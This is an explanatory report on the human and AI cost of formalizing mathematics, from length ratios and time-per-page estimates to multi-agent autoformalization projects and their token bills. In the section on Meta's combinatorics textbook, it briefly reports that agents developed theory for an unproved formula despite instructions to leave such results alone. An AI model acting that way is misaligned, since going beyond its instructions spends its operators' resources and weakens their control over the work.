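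Time per page still depends on how detailed the source is. If the 80 pages had been condensed to 40 and the work had still taken 284 days, each page would have taken about a week. The measure also depends on the formalizers' experience, requires them to record their time, and leaves out the computing resources used.

A cost in dollars can combine wages, computing and AI fees in one figure, but it is hard to decide which costs belong to which theorem. Lu and colleagues recorded $20,206 in AI fees for their whole library and estimated that $5,548 of this was for the main theorem. They divided the fees in proportion to the amount of code, and the theorem and its background account for about 62,000 of the library's 227,000 lines. The cost per theorem, like the length ratio, therefore depends on which background is counted. The fees exclude the pay of the researchers who supervised the work, and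 any dollar figure goes out of date as prices change.

### The formalization factor

Kontorovich argues that the number of lines no longer says much about human effort, because AI systems can write thousands of them quickly. He proposes a ratio of times instead:

formalization factor = time to discover and formalize a result ÷ time to discover it and write it up informally

In September 2025 his rough, unmeasured estimate of this factor was "perhaps 10, perhaps 100", depending on the field and on how well the mathematician knows Lean. He thought a major reason for the high value was that many areas lacked the formal foundations needed even to state their theorems.

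Unlike the other measures, the formalization factor includes discovery. A proof assistant can help a mathematician catch a mistake early or keep track of a complicated argument, and this might save more time than writing the formal proof takes. The factor could then fall below 1, at which point Kontorovich expects most mathematicians to switch to working formally.

But including discovery time can also hide how long formalization takes. Suppose a result takes 10 weeks to discover, 2 weeks to write up and 110 weeks to formalize. The factor is (10 + 110) ÷ (10 + 2) = 10. If discovery had taken 50 weeks, the factor would be (50 + 110) ÷ (50 + 2), or about 3, even though formalization took just as long.

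The factor is also hard to measure, because the same person can't discover a theorem for the first time both informally and with a proof assistant. At least one of the two durations usually has to be an estimate. And because the factor counts only time, a mathematician could lower it by spending a large sum on AI.

### Why keep the length ratio?

The de Bruijn factor is much easier to measure than these alternatives. It takes only two files and a few minutes, and anyone with the same files and compression program can reproduce the result. Nobody has to remember how long the work took or decide how to divide a bill. The factor also directly measures one burden of formalization, the length of the text.

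The ratio can be used to compare projects across decades, including those that left no record of hours or spending, but the units must be consistent. L. S. van Benthem Jutting, who translated Landau's book into Automath, compared the number of formal expressions with the number of German words. His highest ratio for a chapter was 6.4, which can't be compared directly with Wiedijk's ratio of 3.7 for the compressed files of the whole book.

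Comparisons of de Bruijn factors are most useful when the informal text stays the same. A new formalization of Landau's book in a modern proof assistant could be compressed and its size divided by the 42 kilobytes that Wiedijk used for the informal text. Landau's level of detail would then be the same in both ratios, although the new formalization might still be shorter because the proof assistant's library already contains some of the material.

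## How much human labour did large formalizations take before AI wrote the code?

Before AI systems could write long formal proofs, people wrote them by hand, using tactics to fill in routine steps. Publications often give the number of lines in a formal proof but much less often the time it took, as Bernstein (2025) points out in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, so people planning large projects mostly relied on rules of thumb for the time per page.

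### Time per page

In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk (2005) estimated that formalizing a page of an undergraduate textbook takes about one work-week of five eight-hour days. Writing a good informal version of the same page takes about half a day, a tenth as long. Barendregt's 2007 version of the estimate assumes four formal pages for each informal one, so a formal page takes about 10 hours to write, compared with 4 hours for an informal one. He expected both the number of formal pages per informal page and the time to formalize it to fall.

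Hales (2008), in *Formal Proof*, called one week per page the standard benchmark and priced it at US$150 per page "at an outsourced wage". For a 40-hour week, that is $3.75 an hour, which assumes workers in a low-wage country. Hales was citing an accepted figure, so his paper doesn't independently confirm the 2005 estimate. He also imagined formalizing 100,000 pages of core mathematics. At his rates, this would cost $15 million and take almost 2,200 person-years, if a person works 46 weeks a year.

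The third rule gives a lower estimate. Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote in 2014, in a passage that Bernstein quotes, that under ideal circumstances an expert could formalize half a page to a page of a substantial text in "a long, uninterrupted day". That is one to two days per page, compared with five under the older rule.

Much of the difference arises because Avigad and Harrison described a day when everything goes well. An ordinary week also includes days lost to a badly chosen definition or to elementary facts missing from the library. An expert who has only one ideal day a week, and finishes a page on it, works at the 2005 rate. Avigad and Harrison also had an expert in mind, while the older rule doesn't specify who does the work, and libraries had grown in the nine years between the two estimates. The type of text probably has the opposite effect, since a substantial mathematical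 text may be harder to formalize than an undergraduate textbook.

The Mizar project took half a week per page and Larson's theorem took two and a half weeks, so actual projects can be faster or slower than the one-week rule.

### An undergraduate curriculum

Around 2000, Wiedijk used this kind of rate to estimate the labour needed to build a whole library. He thought mathematicians would start formalizing their work routinely once a library contained everything they take for granted, which he equated with the undergraduate curriculum. In *Selecting the Domain of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, he had compared the mathematics programs of six Dutch universities, which were almost identical and covered the same 12 subjects, including algebra, analysis, probability and topology.

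Wiedijk's *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* assumes one textbook of 400 pages for each subject, with 3 kilobytes of text per page and a de Bruijn factor of 4:

12 × 400 × 3 × 4 = 57,600 kilobytes ≈ 56 megabytes of formal text

He then needed the labor per megabyte, for which he had two data points. A project at Nijmegen to formalize the fundamental theorem of algebra, which concerns the roots of polynomials, had produced about 1 megabyte in roughly 3 person-years. In the Mizar library, an average article of 70 kilobytes took about a month to write, or a month and a half with later revisions, which comes to about 2 person-years per megabyte. Wiedijk took the midpoint, 2.5:

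56 megabytes × 2.5 person-years per megabyte ≈ 140 person-years

This is about 12 person-years per textbook, or 1.3 working weeks per page, which is close to the rule of one week per page that he and Barendregt published in 2005. Under that rule, the 4,800 pages would take 104 person-years. At Avigad and Harrison's rate, they would take 21 to 42 person-years, but only if every working day were ideal.

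The 140 person-years are a forecast, and Wiedijk gave reasons it could be too high or too low. It could be too high because better proof assistants might lower the de Bruijn factor or let people write formal text faster. It could be too low because textbooks take some hard results for granted. A book on complex variables may spend only a few lines on the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into two regions. Mizar users had been formalizing that theorem since 1992 and had written about 30 articles, or around 4 person-years of work, without finishing.

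The estimate also assumes that people work through the textbooks systematically. By Wiedijk's count, the Mizar library already represented about 90 person-years of labor, almost two-thirds of his total. But most of its articles covered topics outside the curriculum, such as more advanced mathematics and applications in computer science. Mathlib, too, still lacked some standard undergraduate material in 2026, according to *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026).

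### Landmark projects

The best-known formalizations each aimed at a single famous theorem. The table gives their size and duration, and person-years where someone has estimated them. A dash means no figure is given.

| Project and main system | People | Calendar time | Person-years | Formal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's *Grundlagen*, Automath | Van Benthem Jutting | Finished in 1975 | — | 736 kilobytes |
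| Fundamental theorem of algebra, Coq | Geuvers and others | Finished in 2000 | About 3 (estimated afterwards) | About 1 megabyte |
| Four-color theorem, Coq | Gonthier | 5 years, from 2000 | — | Roughly 50,000 lines |
| Prime number theorem, Isabelle | Avigad and others | 1.5 years | — | Almost 30,000 lines |
| Odd order theorem, Coq | 15 authors | 6 years, from 2006 | — | Over 150,000 lines |
| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck), HOL Light | 22 authors | 11.5 years, 2003–2014 | 20 (forecast); 20 (estimated afterwards) | About 500,000 lines |
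| Liquid tensor experiment, Lean | Commelin and others | 19 months, 2020–2022 | — | — |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, Lean | Tao and volunteers | About 3 weeks, 2023 | — | — |

Min and colleagues give the durations for the prime number theorem and the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. The line count for the four-color theorem is inferred from *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015), which describes the formal text of the odd order theorem as almost three times as large.

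Only two of the eight projects have a person-year figure, and neither comes from a record of hours worked. For the others, calendar time and the number of authors give only loose limits on the labour.

The odd order theorem shows how loose estimates of this labour can be. It says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it can be built up from commutative groups. The original 1963 proof filled 255 pages. LRI's *DIGITEO seminar, June 20 2013* (2013), an announcement of a lecture by Gonthier, describes the formalization as six years of almost full-time work. That is about 6 person-years if only one person worked at that rate, or about 90 if all 15 authors did.

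At one week per page, the 255 pages would have taken 5.5 person-years. The real total was probably well above that, because the team did much more than transcribe the proof. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues (2013) report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that they built reusable libraries for finite groups, linear algebra, Galois theory and other subjects. For the proof itself, they mostly followed two later books in which group theorists had simplified the 1963 version.

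### Twenty work-years for the Kepler conjecture

Flyspeck has the best-known labor figure of any formalization. Hales launched the project to verify the proof he wrote with Samuel Ferguson, after referees spent years on it and gave up without certifying that it was correct. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof*, in about 2006 he expected the project to take about 20 work-years, for example ten people for two years. In 2008 he wrote that it might take "as many as twenty".

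The Flyspeck project took more than eleven years from announcement to completion. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) dates the announcement to January 2003, and the project gives its completion date as August 10, 2014. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) again estimates the labor at 20 work-years.

The later figure is a round estimate, so its match with the forecast is weak confirmation. It is safer to read it as a rough minimum. In 2014, before the project was finished, Hales suspected that it had already passed 20 person-years. The PhD theses also suggest a higher total. Hales and colleagues list five that were directly related to Flyspeck. If each included two years of formalization, as Wiedijk assumed for a PhD, the students alone contributed 10 person-years, half of the estimated total.

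Even 20 person-years is about three times the page rule's estimate, which is 6.5 person-years for the informal proof's 300 pages of text at a week per page. But the proof also relied on three computer programs, which the team had to verify. The hardest part was a set of about a thousand inequalities. Alexey Solovyev had to optimize the formal calculation extensively before it could run, and it still took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

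Some of Flyspeck's labour went into improving the mathematics. Hales recalls asking himself every week whether it would help more to revise the proof or to formalize it as it stood. Until shortly before the end, the answer was always to revise. The revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a new way to divide space into cells, which made the text much shorter but the computer calculations longer. The project also corrected hundreds of small errors. A team that started from a polished proof would have avoided much of this work, so Flyspeck's total includes more than the labour of translating a proof into formal text.

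### Why some projects took weeks and others took years

The liquid tensor experiment began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a difficult theorem from his joint work with Dustin Clausen. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) dates its completion to July 14, 2022, and quotes Scholze's progress report from June 2021. By then the team had verified the whole part of the argument that he had been unsure about. By this account, the most useful result came six months into the 19-month project.

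The team had to formalize much of condensed mathematics, the theory Scholze's theorem belongs to, before they could state the theorem in Lean. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, which took only about three weeks, needed far less new theory. Its blueprint also let volunteers work in parallel, and Tao, who had co-written the proof, helped lead the formalization.

Bernstein's work suggests that missing background affects labour more than the length of the proof does. He wrote formal proofs for four of his papers, starting as a beginner, and each took a few weeks. One formalization has 2,150 lines and another has 9,951. For two other papers, he estimated that he would first need a few months each to add the necessary background to a library.

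These projects also show why line counts are a poor guide to labor. If the 9,951 lines took four weeks, Bernstein wrote about 2,500 lines a week. At that speed, one person could have written the 150,000 lines for the odd order theorem in 60 weeks, but the project took a team six years. Some lines also take very little work to produce. Hales had shortcuts that generated long stretches of formal text from a few keystrokes.

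Writing a formal proof is also faster for the person who discovered the informal one, because nobody has to spend time working out what the author meant. Bernstein estimated that everything else in his four papers easily took a year, or about 13 weeks per paper. If each formal proof took 3 weeks, the formalization factor was about

(13 + 3) ÷ 13 ≈ 1.2

The ratio would be a little over 2 for a paper that needed another three months of background. Both values are far below Kontorovich's guess of 10 to 100, but that guess also covered fields whose foundations are missing from Lean. Some of Bernstein's year went into software, which lowers the ratio, and he warns against generalizing from a few cases.

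### How volunteer labor hides the cost

A project can finish in three weeks and still take a lot of work. If 20 people each spend half their working time on it, they put in 30 person-weeks of full-time work. More volunteers might bring the finish date forward without reducing the total labour.

Volunteers rarely keep timesheets, and nobody pays them, so their hours don't appear in any budget. Much of the other labour is also hard to count, because universities pay professors and PhD students to do research, and formalization is only part of what they do. A grant, such as the one that supports the human-led project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, does leave a record of the time it pays for.

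The cost also depends on the wage assumed. Twenty work-years, or 920 working weeks, would cost $138,000 at Hales's outsourced rate of $150 a week, but $2 million at $100,000 a year in salary and overheads.

A project's total may also leave out work on the libraries it uses. The three weeks for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture don't include the years that contributors had already spent on Mathlib. Flyspeck relied on HOL Light libraries for geometry and analysis, mostly written by John Harrison, then at Intel. These libraries grew largely because Flyspeck needed them, but it is unclear whether the 20 work-years include his time. The proof also needed maintenance after it was complete. Hales notes that Harrison later changed how his analysis library defines limits, and someone had to update Flyspeck's formal text to match.

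## Why did formalization take people so long?

Part of formalizing a proof is translating settled mathematics into the proof assistant's language, which a program can take over, at least in principle. The rest is design, such as deciding how to represent a permutation or what counts as an algorithm. These questions have several workable answers, and a poor choice makes every later proof harder.

Bernstein's case studies are the most detailed account of how people spent the time. They give start and end dates for four projects and describe what slowed him down. He kept no record of his hours and did other work in the same weeks, so the dates only set upper limits on the time he spent.

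| Subject | Proof assistant | Calendar time | Informal text | Formal lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building permutations from swaps | HOL Light | 15 days, 2020 | 4 pages | 2,150 |
| Cost of attacks on lattice cryptography | HOL Light | 23 days, 2023 | 13 pages | 9,951 |
| Speed of an algorithm for greatest common divisors | HOL Light | 3.7 weeks, 2021 and 2023 | — | — |
| Decoding Goppa codes, which correct errors in data | Lean | 15 days, 2023 | 5.5 pages | 3,632 |
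| The same theorems about Goppa codes | HOL Light | 12 days, 2023 | 5.5 pages | 9,317 |

The third row has no lengths because a 3,711-line script generates the formal proofs, and the original argument was partly a computation.

Line counts predict these times badly. Bernstein produced about 143 lines a day in the first project and 776 a day in the last. At the first rate, the last project would have taken 65 days instead of 12. Many of the lines came from copying and pasting, and a small Python script printed a large share of the 9,951 lines. He might produce many lines in one minute and spend the next staring at an error. The number of informal pages predicted the time better in this small sample, with each page taking 1.8 to 3.8 days.

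### Learning the system

As a beginner in September 2020, Bernstein learned most of HOL Light's notation quickly but got stuck on how to state a theorem about permutations of {0, 1, …, n − 1}.

On paper, a permutation of {0, 1, …, n − 1} is a function from that set to itself. In HOL Light, the notation f(x) works only when f is defined on a whole type, such as the natural numbers, and {0, 1, …, n − 1} is not a type. He could have represented the permutation as a set of pairs (x, f(x)), but then he would have needed a new operation to look up values, and readers would have had to check its definition. He asked for advice on a mailing list, and HOL Light's author suggested using a permutation of all the natural numbers that leaves n and everything above it in place.

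For n = 3, the permutation that sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 becomes a function p with

p(0) = 1, p(1) = 2, p(2) = 0, and p(k) = k for every k ≥ 3.

The last condition ensures that each permutation has exactly one representative. Without it, two functions could agree on 0, 1 and 2 but differ at 7, and HOL Light would treat them as different even though they stand for the same permutation. Composing or inverting functions that meet all the conditions gives another function that meets them.

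Choosing this representation is a design decision, unlike learning the notation, which is translation work. Bernstein needed only an email to make that decision because an expert already knew a good answer.

Small syntax problems also took time. For example, when he applied a lemma about arbitrary functions to a particular function g, he had to spell out the types of g's inputs and outputs, although the rest of the proof already determined them. Finding and fixing such a problem often took him much more than a minute. This work is pure translation, and another interface to HOL Light already removes the need to spell out these types.

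### Finding lemmas, and what automation finds

HOL Light's library includes the theorem that m mod n = m exactly when n = 0 or m < n. Its proof is a single line that names four earlier theorems and calls `MESON_TAC`, a tactic that searches for a way to combine them. The tactic separates the cases n = 0 and n ≠ 0 by itself, in a tiny fraction of a second.

The user still has to name the right theorems. Bernstein once listed the wrong lemma and lost a minute while the search ran without result, far longer than a typical step took. He also had to cite the rule that two functions are equal if they have the same values, which mathematicians use without comment. Sometimes he found it faster to reprove a simple fact, such as that an odd natural number is at least 1, than to look for it in the library.

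Programs were doing much of the work of translating proofs into formal language before language models. With Isabelle's Sledgehammer, the user doesn't have to name the theorems a step needs. Other tools do calculations, such as a HOL Light command that takes a formula and returns a theorem stating its derivative. With tools like these, a formal proof can take less time to write than an informal one. An author who weakens a hypothesis can also have the computer recheck the proof at once.

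The union-closed proof by Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson, who used no language models, shows the limits of this automation. One key fact took a single command, but another step needed about 28 lines. That step says that if you count the sets containing each element and add up the counts, you get the sum of the sizes of all the sets. On paper, this is clear at a glance from counting the same pairs in two ways. In Isabelle, they planned an induction that adds one set at a time and stated the intermediate equations, and automation then proved most of the small steps.

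### Choosing definitions that fit together

Bernstein's two versions of the Goppa theorems show how a library's design affects its users. One ten-line proof relies on the fact that 2t homogeneous linear equations in 2t + 1 unknowns always have a nonzero solution. To use Lean's lemmas about such equations, he had to number the unknowns with elements of a special type, `Fin n`, each of which is a pair of a number m and a proof that m < n. But the lemmas about polynomials used ordinary natural numbers, and the lemmas about sums used sometimes one and sometimes the other, so he kept having to convert between them.

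HOL Light has no such type when n is a variable, so its lemmas are usually about subsets of the natural numbers and fit together without conversions. However, its formulas are longer. For example, `g^2` in Lean was `ring_mul(x_ring k) g g` in HOL Light. Each conversion in Lean is easy, but it is needed because of design decisions that other people made when they built the library.

Bernstein also had to make such decisions. Mathematicians usually give the zero polynomial the degree −∞, which makes arithmetic with degrees awkward. In HOL Light he avoided −∞ by working with 2 to the power of the degree, which is 0 for the zero polynomial. In Lean he used the library's definition and had to prove several facts about calculating with −∞.

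He took 12 days in HOL Light and 15 in Lean, but he had already finished three projects in HOL Light and was new to Lean, so the difference doesn't show that HOL Light is faster in general. He also wrote the HOL Light version second, although he doubts that this helped much, because he already knew the informal proofs well when he started the first version. Part of the difference was time spent waiting for Lean, which often took several seconds to respond because it reprocessed the whole proof after every change. To keep the delays tolerable, he split 20 lemmas off his longest proof, compared with 4 in HOL Light.

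### Building missing background

In the Goppa project, Bernstein counted about 37% of the compressed Lean text and 54% of the HOL Light text as background. In HOL Light, he had to define the degree of a polynomial over a general ring and prove that a system with more unknowns than equations has a nonzero solution. Lean's library already had both in the form he needed.

Missing background also kept him from formalizing the two papers that would first need months of library work. One, written with Tanja Lange, concerns lattices (regular grids of points) that arise in number theory. It draws on many classical results, including Dirichlet's unit theorem and the Brauer–Siegel theorem. Textbooks contain the definitions and proofs, so most of the work would be translating them, although someone would still have to choose forms of the definitions that suit the library.

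The other paper is about a common step in designing encryption, which replaces random choices with the output of a public function. One of its theorems limits what any attacking algorithm can achieve. To state it formally, he would first need to define an algorithm that can flip coins and query the public function. All the later proofs would depend on how he chose to define it.

Formalization takes more work because proof assistants have separate libraries. Suppose a paper needs six pieces of background, and two proof assistants each have three of them, but only one piece is in both libraries. Each system lacks three pieces, although only one is missing from both. In 2025, people still did most of the translation of proofs between systems by hand.

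### Filling gaps in the source

Bernstein's dates leave out much of the time he spent filling gaps in the proof. The first public version of his lattice paper, from November 2022, covered the main result in four pages, partly as a sketch. He then wrote a full 13-page proof before starting the HOL Light version. Anyone formalizing the four-page version would have had to fill those gaps too.

The Goppa paper had a worse problem. Five months after Bernstein posted it, a reader, Hovav Shacham, asked how he had obtained one step. A lemma turned out to be false, and Bernstein had to find a longer proof of the theorem. He found one in 2022, the year before he began the formal versions.

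Filling in routine steps is translation, and a tactic can often do it. Replacing a false lemma requires new mathematics, rather than translation or a decision about representation, and nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

### Keeping the code working

A formal proof can stop working when the software or library beneath it changes. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, definitions and theorems written for one early version of Lean might break in the next, and people constantly had to repair the libraries. One way to avoid repairs is to keep using the same versions of the software and libraries. The code for *Verified Programming of Turing Machines in Coq* (Forster, Kunze and Wuttke, 2019) requires Coq 8.8.1 or 8.8.2. It should keep working on those versions, but anyone who wants to combine it with newer libraries has to update it.

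Large projects face a similar problem while people are still writing them. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that the main effort goes into getting all the files to work together, with consistent names, imports and definitions, and not into any single proof. They built an AI system for this task and give no breakdown of human hours, so their claim needs independent support. Most repairs that make files consistent are translation, but when a library's contributors replace a definition, they make a design decision, and everyone who used the old one has to adapt.

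### Complexity theory: short proofs about machines

Nearly all these difficulties occur together in computational complexity theory. In *Verified Programming Of Turing Machines In Coq*, Wuttke explains why informal proofs in this field can be so short. Authors often only sketch a Turing machine. Even when they define it completely, they leave readers to work out the invariants, the facts that remain true as it runs. Many authors also appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure, instead of building the machine.

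An author describing a Turing machine can write "copy the first number to the end of the tape", and readers will accept it. A formal version needs the machine's states and rules, a proof that it leaves the right symbols on the tape, and a limit on the number of steps. Turing machines have no built-in way to run one procedure after another or repeat it in a loop, so the formalizer has to construct that too. Forster and colleagues built tools for this, but after about 19,000 lines they concluded that Turing machines were "inherently infeasible" for formalizing results in complexity theory, as Senellart and Gnatenko (2026) recount in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*.

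People formalizing a theorem about an algorithm's running time may be tempted to leave out the machine that runs it. By a well-known theorem, a computer can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. In 2021 Chan and Norrish formalized the algorithm behind this theorem, but they assumed how long each arithmetic operation takes. Bernstein points out that they never defined the class of polynomial-time problems, so they had not formalized the theorem in its usual sense.

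The Cook–Levin theorem shows how much depends on the choice of model. It concerns SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The theorem says that SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Gäher and Kunze (2021), in *Mechanising Complexity Theory*, based their proof on the lambda calculus, a very small programming language, which made programs much easier to verify than on Turing machines. Frank Balbach kept to Turing machines in *The Cook-Levin theorem* (2023). He first had to show that a special kind of two-tape machine can perform every polynomial-time computation. Senellart and Gnatenko counted the lines that each proof needs, not including outside libraries:

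| Formalization | Model of computation | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| *The Cook-Levin theorem*, Isabelle | Turing machines with several tapes | 43,946 |
| Complexitylib, Lean | Turing machines with several tapes | 29,693 |
| Gäher and Kunze, Rocq | Lambda calculus | 19,658 |
| Senellart and Gnatenko, Lean | Logical formulas | 6,262 |

The shortest version relies on a theorem from the 1970s that describes NP without referring to machines or running time. A problem is in NP exactly when it can be defined by a certain kind of formula that begins "there exist relations such that". For example, a graph's vertices can be colored with two colors so that no edge joins two of the same color exactly when there is a set X of vertices such that every edge has one end in X and one end outside it. Once the library was in place, Senellart and Gnatenko needed a median of 869 lines to add another problem.

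The two Lean rows are the fairest comparison because both proofs use the same underlying libraries. One proof is almost five times as long as the other. But the table is little guide to how long people worked, because Senellart and Gnatenko wrote most of their proofs with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. They chose the approach and designed or reviewed the main definitions themselves.

Each choice of model also rules something out. The logical approach has no measure of running time, so people can't use it to state the theorem that machines with enough extra time can solve more problems, which Complexitylib proves. *Proof-Producing Translation of Functional Programs into a Time & Space Reasonable Model* (2025) notes that the versions of the lambda calculus used so far don't, in general, measure memory realistically. It proposes a simple machine-like language instead, with an automatic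 translation from ordinary functional programs, but a person has to choose the language before the translation can be automated.

In two recent papers, AI wrote the formal proofs, but people still checked the definitions. A Claude model wrote the formal proof for *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026). The paper's author knew of no established library for the subject, so the formalization includes new definitions. The author inspected them but warns that they could still contain errors. AI agents wrote the formal proofs for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), and its author checked the main definitions and statements.

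### Is it "often affordable" to formalize one's own paper?

Bernstein argues that it is often practical for authors to include formal proofs of their own theorems. His four successes show that it can be, even for someone new to proof assistants, but he had some advantages. He already had detailed informal proofs, the libraries contained most of the background, and he was an experienced programmer who could write a script when a calculation became tedious. The dates also leave out related work, such as the week he spent on an appendix comparing the formal and informal statements about Goppa codes.

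The evidence for "often" is weaker. Of six papers, Bernstein formalized four and judged the other two too time-consuming for now. Even if these were a random sample of mathematical papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 22% to 96%. They are one author's papers, mostly connected with cryptography, so the real uncertainty is larger. Bernstein asks other authors to publish their times too.

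Experience elsewhere is mixed. *QED in Context* (Shi, Torczon and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 report that about a quarter of recent papers at POPL, a leading programming languages conference, came with formal proofs. Many researchers in that field evidently find the effort acceptable, but they are unusually familiar with the tools, and Shi and colleagues still describe formal proofs as hard to produce. Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues (2025) work in cryptography, Bernstein's own field. For *How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?*, they formalized one security proof three times, and they still consider such work prohibitively complex in many interesting cases.

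## What does formalization cost when AI systems write the code?

In two weeks around the end of 2025, one researcher's AI system wrote 130,000 lines of formal text, almost as many as 15 people had written over six years to formalize the odd order theorem. Formalization by an AI system is usually called autoformalization. Most of its direct cost is the price of tokens, the units in which AI companies count and charge for text. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Companies charge more for output tokens, which a model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Users can pay for each token or buy a flat monthly subscription, and this choice alone can greatly change the apparent cost.

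### How a multi-agent system works

Large projects divide the work among many agents. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop with software tools, writing some Lean, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. AutoformBot, which Rammal and colleagues built at Meta, follows steps that most of these systems share.

A planning agent reads the book and draws a graph of its definitions and theorems, much like a blueprint. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, give a small example, the theorem behind the sensitivity conjecture. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. The theorem says that any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, just over half, includes one that is joined by edges to at least √n others in the set. The proof encodes the cube as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and uses three main lemmas about its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the matrix acts:

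- Half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n, and the other half are −√n.
- Deleting a row and the matching column moves the largest eigenvalue no lower than the old second-largest one, and so on down the list.
- Some corner in the set has at least as many neighbors in the set as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

Keeping only the chosen corners means deleting 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows. The matrix had 2ⁿ⁻¹ eigenvalues equal to √n, one more than the number of deletions, so the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. Some corner therefore has at least √n neighbors in the set.

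Once the plan exists, agents write the formal statements and put `sorry` in place of the proofs. Other agents then work on the proofs in parallel. The three lemmas above don't depend on one another, so three agents can prove them while a fourth derives the theorem from their statements. In AutoformBot, each agent edits its own copy of the project, so its unfinished work can't break another agent's copy. Several agents may try to prove the same statement at once, and the system keeps the first proof that passes every check.

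Reviewing agents then compare each new statement with the book and look for hidden assumptions. Approved changes join a queue, and the system adds several at a time to the main project and compiles the result. If compilation fails, it splits the batch to find the change that caused the error.

When an agent fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes advice that the next agent must read. It may also suggest splitting the task. Sometimes the statement itself has to change. During the work on the sensitivity conjecture, one agent based its plan on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

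Rammal and colleagues tested how much these steps help by removing them one at a time, on a short combinatorics text with 39 target statements. With the same token budget, the full system completed 77% of the targets, compared with 64% when the planner could not revise its plan, 57% without the agent that studies failures, and 51% without checks on the targets after each merge. The choice of model mattered even more. With a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%. These results come from one short text, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other books.

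### A topology text for about $100

The cheapest large project used hardly any of this machinery. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, connected ChatGPT (mostly version 5.2) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a fast proof checker and left the two running in a long loop. The source text was the 241 pages of general topology in a textbook by Munkres.

The project began on November 21, 2025, and had produced 160,000 lines by January 4, 2026. About 130,000 of them date from the last two weeks, for which Urban paid about $100 in subscription fees. They include a proof, more than 10,000 lines long, of the Tietze extension theorem, which gives conditions under which a continuous function on part of a space extends to the whole space.

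Urban achieved this low price without a rich library. He used Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant with a core library of basic set theory and numbers. However, the $100 excludes the first month, when the system produced about 1,000 lines a day, compared with over 9,000 a day in the last two weeks.

### A combinatorics textbook for about $100,000

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of about 500 pages (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). They chose it because Mathlib contained the background it needs but little of its content. In one week, about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents produced 130,000 lines of code and formalized all 340 target theorems and definitions.

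The agents read 83 billion input tokens and wrote 561 million output tokens. The input total is so large because an agent reads its whole conversation again at every step. An average agent took 55 steps, and its conversation grew to roughly 99,000 tokens, but the repeated reading added up to 2.8 million. The figures imply prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Without any discount, the cost would be

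$416,000 for input + $14,000 for output = $430,000

AI companies charge much less, typically a tenth of the input price, for text that a model has recently read and that they have kept in a cache. The project's logs don't show how often this discount applied, so Gloeckle and colleagues estimated it. If an agent takes T steps of equal length, caching multiplies the input cost by

(0.05T² + 3.05T) ÷ (0.5T² + 0.5T)

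The T² terms come from rereading old text, which costs a tenth as much with caching. The 3.05T term is mostly the cost of reading new text and storing it in the cache. For T = 54.8, the ratio is about 0.21, which reduces the input cost to $86,000 and the total to $100,000, or $200 per page and about $300 per target. Applying the formula separately to each type of agent gives about $91,000, so the estimate doesn't depend much on treating all agents as average.

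Most of this money did not buy finished proofs:

| What happened to the agent's work | Agents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the project | 3,490 | 20% |
| Approved but not merged | 589 | 2% |
| Stopped after too many revisions or steps | 987 | 8% |
| Ended without a change because another task blocked it | 4,668 | 10% |
| Ended without a change for another reason | 14,192 | 9% |
| Lost when the system failed or restarted | 6,120 | 52% |

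The fifth row probably includes most of the 13,600 reviewing agents, whose job was to judge changes rather than make them, so not all of it is waste. The last row is mostly waste. Early in the run, the agents' file operations overloaded a shared disk and timed out, and the team had to restart the system several times.

Agents also did work nobody had asked for. The book mentions a formula for counting the ways to cover a board with dominoes but doesn't prove it. Agents began to develop the theory needed to prove the formula, despite instructions to leave such results alone. Agents working on three different chapters also defined the same object separately, and other agents later had to reconcile the definitions.

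Gloeckle and colleagues expect that better coordination alone could cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10, to between $20 and $67 per page. A threefold reduction is plausible given the figures in the table, since avoiding the lost runs would by itself roughly halve the number of tokens.

### Twenty-six books, about 71% complete

AutoformBot was the successor to the combinatorics system. Rammal and colleagues used it to build a library called ATLAS from 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes, at about a week per book. By May 2026 the system had formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71.3%) but had not finished any of the books. The formalization took about 484,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines.

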